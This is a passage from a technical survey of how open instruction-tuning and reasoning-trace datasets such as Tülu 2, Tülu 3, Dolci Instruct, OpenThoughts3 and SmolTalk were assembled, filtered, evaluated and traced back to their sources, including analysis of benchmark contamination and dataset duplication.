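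Ivison and colleagues included 30,000 OpenOrca examples with GPT-4's answers in the Tülu 2 mixture and cut the sample of Flan's chain-of-thought data from 100,000 examples to 50,000. They then trained LLaMA-2 models on the old and new mixtures.

| LLaMA-2 size | GSM8K, first mixture | GSM8K, Tülu 2 mixture | BBH, first mixture | BBH, Tülu 2 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 37.0 | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
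| 13 billion | 53.0 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| 70 billion | 74.5 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The team says the GSM8K loss is "likely" due to the smaller amount of chain-of-thought data, which includes GSM8K's own training problems. The BBH prompts also asked for reasoning, and those scores rose for two of the three model sizes, so the models had probably lost some practice at problems like GSM8K's rather than a general ability to reason in steps. The GSM8K evidence is also thin, because if the test still had only 200 questions, as in the team's earlier work, the largest drop is 14 questions and the smallest is three.

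### Long traces and who writes them

In 2022 and 2023, chain-of-thought completions were usually a few sentences long. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write much longer traces, in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes backtrack. Once some developers made these traces visible, others could use them as training data. Each example has a question, a trace and a final answer, and a reasoning model usually writes the trace and the answer.

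Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter. For each option they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on it (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned) and averaged eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. Several results contradicted common practice:

- **Sources.** Questions from the two best programming sources gave an average of 41.3, while the same number of questions from the best 16 gave 36.4. Questions written by models did about as well as questions written by people.
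- **Repeated answers.** Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting one answer each to many more questions.
- **Checking answers.** For mathematics, keeping only answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0, against 41.6 for a random selection of the same size.
- **Teacher.** Traces from QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, taught mathematics better than traces from DeepSeek-R1 (44.2 against 41.6), although DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on several of the tests.

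Two differences between the experiments may explain why the result on sources seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding about variety. Guha and colleagues added sources in order of quality, so every wider mixture also contained weaker questions. They also tested only three subjects, whereas BBH has many unrelated tasks. Choosing harder questions, or questions that drew long answers from a model, did work better than choosing at random.

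Nobody has fully explained why a weaker model can be the better teacher. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) describes a growing view that the teacher's traces must be informative without differing too much from what the student would write. The smallest students can have particular trouble. After plain fine-tuning on a mixture of short and long reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model in *Ministral 3* (2026) became verbose and repetitive and sometimes never stopped generating text. Its developers reduced the problem by training it to match a larger model's token probabilities, which provide more information than the teacher's chosen words alone.

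Guha and colleagues combined their best choices in OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 mathematics, 250,000 programming and 100,000 science examples, all with traces from QwQ-32B. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it to make OpenThinker3-7B. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) later tested both models the same way, which shows what the traces changed.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
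| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6.3 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.6 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 77.2 | 77.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 21.5 | 18.0 |
| IFEval (meeting stated requirements) | 73.4 | 51.7 |
| Safety | 73.4 | 31.6 |

After training on a million examples of careful reasoning about mathematics, the model became far better at competition mathematics, but its scores on the two tests closest to factual knowledge barely changed. It also became much worse at meeting stated requirements and handling unsafe requests safely, neither of which the training data covered.

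### The Olmo 3 Think data

The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 Think on long reasoning traces for ordinary requests as well as technical ones. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model has about 2.27 million examples.

| Source of prompts | Examples | Writer of most traces and answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3, mathematics | 753,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Python problems | 467,000 | QwQ-32B |
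| Requests with checkable requirements | 359,000 | QwQ-32B |
| Aya | 99,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Safety datasets | 90,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| WildChat | 83,000 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| OpenAssistant | 6,800 | DeepSeek-R1 |

The volunteers of OpenAssistant and Aya had written replies as well as prompts, but only their prompts remain here.

Ettinger and colleagues filtered the examples heavily. They ran the Python solutions against tests written by GPT-4.1 and used software to check whether answers met their stated requirements. A length limit had cut off some OpenThoughts3 traces before they reached an answer, so the team had QwQ-32B regenerate them with the limit doubled. They also removed traces that repeated themselves, mentioned other AI developers or reflected Chinese political values. Guha and colleagues' result on checking answers has little bearing on these last filters, which control what the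 model picks up from its teachers besides reasoning.

To decide what to include, the team started from 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples and added up to 100,000 from one other group at a time. Adding requests with requirements raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, and adding chat prompts from WildChat and OpenAssistant raised AlpacaEval from 19.0 to 38.5. The requests with requirements also improved results beyond the added skill, raising MMLU from 52.4 to 64.1, probably by helping the model use what it knew or state its answer in the expected form.

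Imitating a stronger model's reasoning eventually stopped helping. When Ettinger and colleagues trained an already tuned 7-billion-parameter model further on traces from Qwen3-32B, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5 and it did worse on all ten tests, even though Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2. They then paired each trace with a worse one from a tiny model and trained the student to prefer the better of the two, which raised the average to 72.9. They suspect that imitation failed because the new traces were weaker than those the student had already learned from. A poor match between teacher and student could have the same effect.

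Reasoning traces also helped a model that replies without them. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Instruct did better when they started its training from the Think model. T5 similarly improved at direct answers after training on the CoT Collection. Some benefit of the reasoning data evidently carries over to short replies, though a model that starts from Think has also had much more training.

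### Does the data teach reasoning or bring it out?

In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review evidence for and against the view that reasoning traces mainly bring out an ability the model already has. Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from very small or faulty datasets. They report that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough for a large improvement, and that in one experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025), ten examples with corrupted content were enough. Ten faulty examples can't teach a model mathematics, but they can show it that it should write at length before answering. Scrambling the structure of traces also does more damage than corrupting their content.

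Evidence for the other side often uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. Training that makes the right approach more common can greatly raise the single-attempt score while adding few problems to those the model could already solve in many attempts. If pass@k also rises at large $k$, the model may have gained a new ability. Yu and colleagues cite several studies that found such a rise after fine-tuning on reasoning. They also cite Yao and colleagues (2026), whose models combined simple skills from their training to solve more complex problems.

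Even this test is inconclusive, because 32 attempts will rarely reveal an ability that works once in 10,000. Yu and colleagues also warn that many of the findings are correlational. Longer traces, for example, also differ in the structure of their reasoning and often in the difficulty of the problem.

In Guha and colleagues' experiments, scores kept rising as the training set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, and rose further with the full 1.2 million. These gains are hard to explain if the traces only trigger a habit the model already has, because a few hundred examples should be enough for that. Accuracy also kept rising with more data in Raghavendra and colleagues' GSM8K experiments.

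Some pretraining now includes written-out reasoning. In the final stages of Olmo 3's base training, its developers used 100 billion tokens that emphasised mathematics and code, and they deliberately included instructions and thinking traces. During that stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8, though the traces were only part of the new material. The 32-billion-parameter base model had the same kind of training before Vergara-Browne and colleagues brought out its GSM8K skill with half a kilobyte of information. Some of that skill may therefore have come from the written-out reasoning in its training data.

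## How are today's open mixtures assembled?

By late 2023, teams that tuned open models usually combined existing datasets rather than collecting a whole dataset themselves, and they spent most of their effort deciding what to keep, cut and rewrite. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI have documented these decisions for four successive mixtures: Tülu 1, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Dolci Instruct. They used Dolci Instruct to tune Olmo 3 Instruct.

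### Tülu 2: cutting a third

| Source | Tülu 1 | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flan 2022, general sample | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Flan 2022, chain-of-thought part | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| ShareGPT | 169,000 | 114,000 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,000 | 20,000 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 35,000 | 7,700 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Dolly | 15,000 | – |
| Evol-Instruct | – | 30,000 |
| OpenOrca | – | 30,000 |
| Tasks on scientific papers | – | 7,500 |
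| LIMA | – | 1,000 |
| Questions about the model itself | – | 140 |
| Total after filtering | 490,445 | 326,154 |

Ivison and colleagues dropped Dolly because it had done poorly in their earlier tests, and halved the number of Flan samples to make the mixture smaller. They kept only the highest-scoring path from each Open Assistant conversation tree. They wrote 140 examples by hand so the model would give its name and developer correctly, then deleted any example that mentioned another system, such as GPT-4 or Claude. Models generated about two-thirds of the answers in the new mixture, up from half.

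The team also raised the maximum length of an example from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. The new limit cuts off only 20 examples in the new mixture, compared with 63,900 under the old one. This matters because a model can't learn how to finish an answer from an example whose end is missing. The change probably also explains why ShareGPT shrank, since splitting conversations into longer pieces produces fewer examples.

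With LLaMA-2 as the base model, the new mixture raised the average over eight tests from 47.8 to 54.2 at 7 billion parameters, from 56.0 to 60.8 at 13 billion and from 71.5 to 72.4 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the gain came from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, so the mixture mostly changed how the models answered people. The average over the other five tests barely changed at any size, because better programming scores offset worse ones in mathematics and multilingual question answering.

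Ivison and colleagues suggest that data quality may matter less for larger models. The ToxiGen results exaggerate this pattern, because the 70-billion-parameter model gave no toxic replies even with the old mixture and so could not improve. Without ToxiGen, the average gains are 2.5, 3.0 and 1.1 points, so the largest model still gained least, but by a much smaller margin.

The Tülu 2 paper also compares its 7-billion-parameter model with one trained on ShareGPT alone, which had been the most promising single dataset in the Tülu 1 study. The model trained on the mixture did better on every evaluation except TruthfulQA. Its largest leads were in multilingual question answering (46.4 against 24.0) and GSM8K (34.0 against 20.0). On AlpacaEval, where Tülu 1 had trailed the ShareGPT model by almost eight points, Tülu 2 was slightly ahead.

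### Tülu 3: one skill at a time

A year later, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, almost tripled the size of the mixture, to 939,344 examples. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 2 mixture and noted the skills in which it lagged behind the best models.
2. For each of those skills, they gathered public datasets, generated new data and looked for the mixture that gave the best score on that skill, ignoring all the others. This estimated how high each score could go.
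3. They combined the specialised mixtures into one.
4. They added and removed datasets, shrank the very large ones and deleted test questions, repeating this to bring the general model closer to the specialised ones.

Mathematics makes up 36% of the resulting mixture and programming 15%. General chat, safety, multilingual data, and a group consisting mostly of Flan data each supply 11 or 12%, and requests with precise requirements supply 3%. ShareGPT was replaced with 100,000 GPT-4 conversations from WildChat because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used in training.

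The team kept existing answers written by people or leading models. GPT-4o usually wrote a new answer if the existing one came from a weaker model or the prompt had none.

#### Removing test questions

To find leaked test questions, the team searched for runs of eight consecutive tokens that occurred in both a test question and a training prompt. They counted a question as leaked if the runs it shared with a single training prompt covered more than half of the question. If more than 2% of a benchmark's questions had leaked into a dataset, the team dropped the dataset. If dropping it would noticeably hurt the model's performance on its development tests, they deleted only the matching examples.

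The method can catch a mathematics problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it would miss one that had been thoroughly reworded. The team also tried comparing questions by meaning, but could not reliably tell a reworded question from a different question on the same subject. Deleting matches removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset, and the later rounds of deletion lowered the model's scores slightly.

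### Persona-driven prompts

A language model that writes thousands of problems from the same request soon repeats itself. Self-Instruct dealt with this by rejecting new instructions that resembled old ones. Lambert and colleagues instead varied the request, using about 250,000 personas from a collection called Persona Hub. Each persona is a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. The software pairs a persona with a task, like creating a coding problem, and GPT-4o writes a problem to suit that person.

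Given hypothetical personas of a beekeeper and a bus driver, GPT-4o might write one problem about jars of honey and another about timetables. Both could still require the same arithmetic, so personas vary the setting more reliably than the method.

The team generated about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems this way. GPT-4o also wrote the worked solutions in mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs. For another 30,000 prompts, the team wrote 33 sample instructions based on the 25 types of requirement in the IFEval benchmark, such as an exact number of paragraphs. They then gave GPT-4o one sample and one persona at a time. Persona-driven data make up 30% of the mixture.

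#### What each part contributed

Lambert and colleagues removed one group of data at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval, scored here with the correction for length.

| Training data | Average of 12 tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
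| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

The full mixture's average stayed between 59.8 and 60.1 across five runs with different random seeds. The drops in the first column are therefore larger than chance differences between runs, though scores on individual tests probably vary more.

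Removing a dataset mainly hurts the skill it targeted. The persona data are a partial exception. Without them, the MATH score fell by only 1.4 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly in Lambert and colleagues' results, although their text says GSM8K fell. The 114,000 mathematics examples from other sources could evidently largely replace the 220,000 new ones.

IFEval, by contrast, fell by 19 points, almost certainly because of the 30,000 prompts with requirements. Since those prompts use the benchmark's own types of requirement, the model may have learned those types better than the general skill. The same may be true of Olmo 3 Instruct, whose data include similar prompts. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.7 on IFEval but 27.4 on IFBench, a test of the same skill that Olmo's developers treated as unseen. IFBench may also be harder.

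#### New data or a new base model?

Replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with Tülu 3 raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 48.3 to 60.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 63.6 to 72.6. This time the larger model gained almost as much as the smaller one. The smaller model's IFEval score rose from 42.3 to 72.8 and its MATH score from 14.0 to 31.5, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 61.8 to 62.1. The average also kept rising as the team trained on larger samples of the mixture, up to the full set, although the TruthfulQA score fell.

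Changing the base model could matter as much as improving the data. When the team trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the same mixture, it scored 49.4 on MATH, 18 points above Llama 3.1 8B. A year's work on the data had raised Llama's MATH score by about the same amount.

### Dolci Instruct: puzzles and tools

For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues more than doubled the size again, to 2,152,112 examples. About a third of the prompts come from sets already in Tülu 3, not counting WildChat, which grew from 100,000 to 302,000 prompts. The main additions are 470,000 logic puzzles and other reasoning problems with checkable answers, 228,000 examples of tool use, 186,000 Python problems and 137,000 new requests with requirements. Another 99,000 are science questions from OpenThoughts3, with the reasoning traces removed so that the model learns to answer directly.

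#### New answers to old prompts

The team also replaced answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1, presumably for the same reason that Tülu 3 used GPT-4o to rewrite answers from weaker models. By 2025, GPT-4 was itself one of the weaker models. Replacing only the answers keeps users' requests, which are still useful, and lets the student learn from a better model. GPT4-Alpaca had shown in 2023 how much new answers to the same prompts could change a model.

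Rewriting answers is harder in conversations with several turns, because if the new answer leaves out a mistake that the user corrects in the next message, that message no longer makes sense.

#### Learning to use tools

A tool-use example records a user's request, the model's calls to outside software, what the software returned, and the final answer. Ettinger and colleagues made three sets of these examples.

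| Set | Source of the tool's output | Records | Different functions | Several calls for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | A live database of research papers | 22,600 | 8 | 42% |
| Web questions | Google search and live web pages | 6,600 | 3 | 76% |
| SimFC | A language model | 200,000 | 42,600 | 24% |

For the live sets, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 worked as agents with real tools, so the records contain real outputs and can include unexpected errors. Such records are hard to produce in large numbers and cover only 11 functions. For SimFC, GPT models wrote everything, including the user's messages and the tool results. This exposes the student to thousands of functions, but a simulated tool may behave more predictably than a real one. The team also put all tool definitions and calls into one format, which they found crucial for reliable tool use.

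#### Testing what to add

To choose the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues started from a base mixture of 100,000 examples and added one category at a time, as they had for the Think data. They ran these experiments on the earlier OLMo 2 model. The table shows six of the eight tests included in its average.

| Training data | Average | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | Coding | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
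| Base mixture | 29.0 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| With WildChat | 30.9 | 51.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| With precise requirements | 30.7 | 51.4 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| With Flan | 30.3 | 51.9 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| With mathematics | 29.3 | 49.9 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| With code | 28.7 | 51.1 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
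| With safety data | 27.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 |

Nearly every category improved the skill it targets and made something else worse. Flan gave the largest gain on BBH, which helps explain why the mixture still includes a collection from 2022. Safety data gave the lowest average, but none of the eight tests measures safety, so the average is not a sound basis for deciding whether to include it. The losses may also depend on the size of the mixture, since removing the safety data from the much larger Tülu 3 mixture left most other scores about the same.

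Other researchers now use Dolci Instruct as ready-made tuning data. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models that differed only in their base training data, then tuned all four on Dolci Instruct.

### Tülu 3 against SmolTalk

Hugging Face built another large open mixture, SmolTalk, for its small SmolLM2 models. It has about 1.1 million examples, and many of its conversations come from Magpie, a method in which a chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and so writes a plausible user request. The other parts include exercises in rewriting, summarising and meeting constraints, as well as mathematics, code and long documents.

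Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used a Llama model to label the examples in Tülu 3 and SmolTalk. About 95% of Tülu 3's examples are single exchanges, while 70% of SmolTalk's are longer conversations. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk.

The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each mixture with the same settings. The last column is for TuluTalk, a selection they made from both mixtures.

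| Test | Base model | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk | TuluTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 41.7 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| BBH | 46.5 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 46.4 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.8 |

Tülu 3 was better for programming and SmolTalk for TruthfulQA and BBH, but their average scores are about a point apart. The two mixtures are very different, yet they brought the same base model to almost the same score on GSM8K and on IFEval. Neither improved MMLU, so the large gains elsewhere don't seem to reflect new general knowledge.

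#### Selecting the best examples

For TuluTalk, Djuhera and colleagues first kept only the examples that the Llama model rated most highly for both prompt and answer. In a trial on a tenth of the data, this selection did worse on IFEval and HumanEval than either source dataset, Tülu 3 or SmolTalk. The filter had removed many requests for information, which made up 12% of the selection, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk. The team then relaxed the thresholds to bring back about 3,000 examples from categories that had shrunk. The HumanEval score rose from 48.8 to 51.2, but the IFEval score fell slightly further.

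The full version has 808,000 examples. It leads SmolTalk by only 0.24 points, about as much as Tülu 3's average moved when Lambert and colleagues changed the random seed. The experiment still supports the claim that a mixture 27% smaller than SmolTalk can do equally well.

### Letting the training run choose

All these teams fixed their proportions by hand before the final run. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, adjust them during training instead. Every 50 steps, their software estimates how useful each dataset currently is. It makes one temporary update to the model on a small batch from the dataset and records the fraction by which the loss on that batch falls. A running average of these results, $Q_k$, sets the probability of drawing the next example from dataset $k$:

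$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_k^{(0)}\, e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}\, e^{\beta Q_j}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here $p_k^{(0)}$ is the dataset's original share and $K$ is the number of datasets. $\beta$ controls how strongly the software favours useful datasets. With $\beta = 5$, if one dataset's $Q$ is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. The last term guarantees every dataset a minimum share.

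That minimum oversamples tiny datasets. With the team's setting of $\gamma = 0.3$, each of the 19 datasets in Tülu 3 gets at least 1.6% of the draws. One of them consists of 24 handwritten prompts about the model itself, repeated ten times. In a run of normal length, the software would draw each of those prompts more than 1,200 times.

| Llama 3.1 8B, average of ten tests | Tülu 2 mixture | Tülu 3 mixture |
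|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| Original shares | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| Adjusted during training | 52.6 | 63.1 |

The gains at this size may be overstated. The scores for the original shares are identical to those Lambert and colleagues published, which suggests that Shin and colleagues copied them rather than retraining the models. Their own runs used a higher learning rate than the published Tülu 3 run, which could account for part of the difference. On a 1-billion-parameter model, adjusting the shares raised the averages by 1.0 and 1.7 points.

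They estimate that this adds 12.7% more computation. That also looks low, because it counts only one pass through the model per dataset, while measuring the loss before and after a temporary update takes several. Even if the reported figures are accurate, the choice of datasets mattered far more than their proportions. Replacing Tülu 2 with Tülu 3 gained more than eleven points, whereas adjusting the proportions gained less than three.

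### Where did Flan go?

The four Allen Institute mixtures all include a sample of Flan 2022, but its share has shrunk.

| Mixture | Flan examples | All examples | Flan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 | 200,000 | 490,445 | 41% |
| Tülu 2 | 100,000 | 326,154 | 31% |
| Tülu 3 | 89,982 | 939,344 | 9.6% |
| Dolci Instruct | 89,981 | 2,152,112 | 4.2% |

Counting OpenOrca, whose prompts also come from Flan, would raise the Tülu 2 figure to about 40%. The number of Flan examples fell sharply only between Tülu 1 and Tülu 2. It has hardly changed since then, and Flan's share has fallen because the rest of the mixture has grown.

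Shares of examples also overstate Flan's weight in training, because its answers are so short. Suppose a batch has two examples, with completions of $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. Software can combine them in two ways:

$$\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{n_1+n_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1}+\frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The left formula weights every token equally, and the right one weights every example equally. If a two-token Flan label shares a batch with a 398-token chat answer, the label has 0.5% of the weight under the left formula and 50% under the right one. Lambert and colleagues found that a widely used software library could switch from one to the other depending on how it divided a batch. They chose to weight tokens equally, which had generally given better results in early tests.

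Under that choice, Flan has very little weight. Based on the average lengths that Wang and colleagues measured, the 100,000 Flan examples in Tülu 2 contain about 4 million completion tokens, compared with at least 41 million in the ShareGPT examples.

#### Instruction data before instruction tuning

Flan now plays a much larger role earlier in training. It supplies 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of Olmo 3's base training. These tokens come from 14.8 million documents, more than 160 times the number of Flan examples in Dolci Instruct. Ettinger and colleagues reused this Flan subset from their previous model, OLMo 2. Another 1.1 billion midtraining tokens come from the Tülu 3 data.

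They included Flan because it had improved question answering in small trial runs. In a larger test, they compared midtraining with and without all instruction data and reasoning traces. Including this data raised the average on base-model tests from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The test does not separate the effect of Flan from that of the traces, which probably account for most of the gain in mathematics.

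The format of this early data can affect the base model's benchmark scores. When the team left the chat markers in the Tülu 3 examples, the model began to produce them in its output. Its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. The team settled on plain text with blank lines between messages.

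Olmo 3's base model has therefore trained on millions of requests with answers before instruction tuning begins. Two projects from 2026 take this further. *FineInstructions* applies the template method at the scale of pretraining, using web documents to fill some 18 million templates drawn from user queries. Flan 2021 was limited in size because it filled its templates with labelled examples, which are far scarcer than ordinary web documents. *It's All Training* uses a single, fully synthetic training stage. Most experiments in this field compare a model before and after instruction tuning, which isn't possible with a model trained in one stage.

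## Where does the data come from, and what happens when the record is lost?

Recent mixtures reuse so many earlier datasets that a single training example can have several origins. An example from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, already has two origins, because SQuAD's builders took passages from 539 Wikipedia articles and hired crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about them (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). If a task collection then adds a template and another team has GPT-4 rewrite the answer, the example has four origins.

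| Part of the example | Origin |
|---|---|
| Passage | Wikipedia's editors |
| Question and original answer | A crowdworker |
| Wording of the request | A template writer |
| New answer | GPT-4 |

Each contributor can introduce errors, and each may have set conditions on how others use the text.

An example's origins can also span several datasets. The Alpaca team had text-davinci-003 write new requests and answers from the Self-Instruct team's seed tasks. A Hugging Face user called hakurei then added Alpaca's data to a larger collection, open-instruct-v1. An Alpaca example in that collection may contain no words by the people who wrote the seed tasks, although their choices influenced it. This history is easy to lose because the record holds only an instruction, an input and an output.

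### Rebuilding the family tree

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to recover such histories automatically. They started from 83 popular datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly, LIMA and Tülu 3. Software agents that run on language models process each dataset in four steps:

1. The software confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face and works out its release date.
2. One agent reads the dataset's description and looks for links to papers, code and blog posts. Other agents fetch these documents and strip out irrelevant text.
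3. Several agents pick out the datasets that went into this one, ignoring any that the documents mention only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they record the type of reuse, their confidence and the supporting evidence.
4. Another agent merges the results, matches informal names to Hugging Face entries and deletes impossible links, such as a source that is newer than the dataset. Newly found sources then go through the same steps.

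The search stops at datasets that have no documented source or that came out before 2020. Human experts review the links in which the agents have low confidence. When a dataset is documented only as building on another, the agents guess the type of reuse or assume that the new dataset includes the old one unchanged.

The resulting graph has 430 datasets and 971 links. Four very large collections (FineWeb, xP3, the Aya Collection and P3) account for almost a third of the links. FineWeb, which has 111 links, is a web corpus for pretraining, so the totals include more than instruction datasets.

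Mathematics data has the longest lineage, averaging 2.92 generations, compared with 1.05 for general data. The most reused source is MATH, a set of competition problems that feeds directly into 19 other datasets. GSM8K feeds into 14, Flan into seven and Alpaca into six. Much of the apparent variety in mathematics data therefore comes from reworking a few sources.

Li and colleagues also report that the number of new general datasets without a known source fell from 41 in 2024 to five in 2025, which they interpret as saturation. However, a source enters the graph only if one of the 83 starting datasets can be traced back to it, and recent sources have had less time to be reused.

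### The same data twice

Losing track of sources can change a mixture's proportions. Suppose a team combines two datasets of 50,000 examples each, unaware that half of the second comes from the first. The first dataset then supplies 75% of the mixture instead of 50%, and 25,000 examples appear twice.

Li and colleagues looked for records that shared the same instruction, input and output. The duplication rate exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 datasets. It was highest in open-instruct-v1, at 46.48%, followed by two programming datasets at 27.96% and 23.12%.

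They attribute the duplicate rate in open-instruct-v1 to Self-Instruct data that entered both directly and through Alpaca. But the Alpaca team took only the seed tasks from Self-Instruct, so the two datasets should have few identical records. Some other overlap probably produced most of the duplicates. The measured rate is the same whatever the explanation, but the case shows that a link in the graph can represent imitation as well as copying.

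Exact matching also misses a lot of repetition. GPT4-Alpaca has the same prompts as Alpaca, but a search for identical records would find few matches because the answers differ.

### Inherited test questions

A dataset can pick up test questions even if its builders never use the test itself. Li and colleagues found questions from two benchmarks in later training datasets: Omni-MATH, which covers olympiad-level mathematics, and TheoremQA, which tests whether models can apply theorems.

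| Training dataset | Documented route | Share of the test's questions found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview | Directly from Omni-MATH | 79.48% |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Directly from Omni-MATH | 57.97% |
| Caco-1.3M | Through the two datasets above | 37.95% |
| Open-Platypus | Directly from TheoremQA | 70.59% |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Through Open-Platypus | 62.33% |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Through OpenHermes-2.5 | 46.43% |

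Caco-1.3M contains 1,672 of Omni-MATH's 4,406 questions. If each appears once, they make up about 0.13% of the dataset, so someone who read 200 random examples would probably see none of them. But training on the whole dataset would expose a model to more than a third of the test.

A link in the graph shows only that test questions could have passed from one dataset to another. The documented route from TheoremQA continues through OpenHermes-2.5 and two more datasets to ScaleDiff-Math, but Li and colleagues list no matching questions there. A match doesn't prove the route either, because olympiad problems are public and a dataset's builders could have found them elsewhere. The search required exact matches, so it would miss a problem with changed numbers, which the Tülu 3 team's method could catch. The graph is therefore most useful for deciding which datasets need a full search.

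### Sampling only from the roots

Li and colleagues then used the graph to build a more varied dataset. They took 31 "root" datasets, meaning those with no known source, and removed exact and near duplicates among the prompts. This reduced 8.7 million examples to 570,000 prompts.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which compares every pair of prompts. From the table of similarities, it calculates weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to one, and then

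$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

If the prompts formed 100 groups of equal size, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the score would be 100.

| Dataset | Examples | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Root datasets only | 570,000 | 452 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 438 |
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 376 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133 |

The lead over OpenHermes-2.5 is only about 3%, and Li and colleagues did not train a model on their selection. A dataset's score doesn't establish whether it is good training data. OpenThoughts3 scored far lower than Tülu 3, but training on it had made a model far better at competition mathematics. The same laboratory could test the selection directly with the standard procedure from its *OpenDataArena* (2025), which trains models on one dataset at a time and has been used for more than 600 runs.

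The method depends on what dataset builders write down. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover a source that nobody reported or that someone deliberately hid. A poorly documented dataset can therefore look like a root. Their 31 roots include GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, a filtered copy of GPT4-Alpaca, whose prompts came from Alpaca. Another root is openr1_hard, whose name suggests it is a selection from OpenR1, which is elsewhere in the graph.

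Another root contains problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, from 1983 to 2024. OpenDataArena uses the 2024 problems as a test, and the steps Li and colleagues describe for building their selection do not include removing test questions.

### Missing and wrong licences

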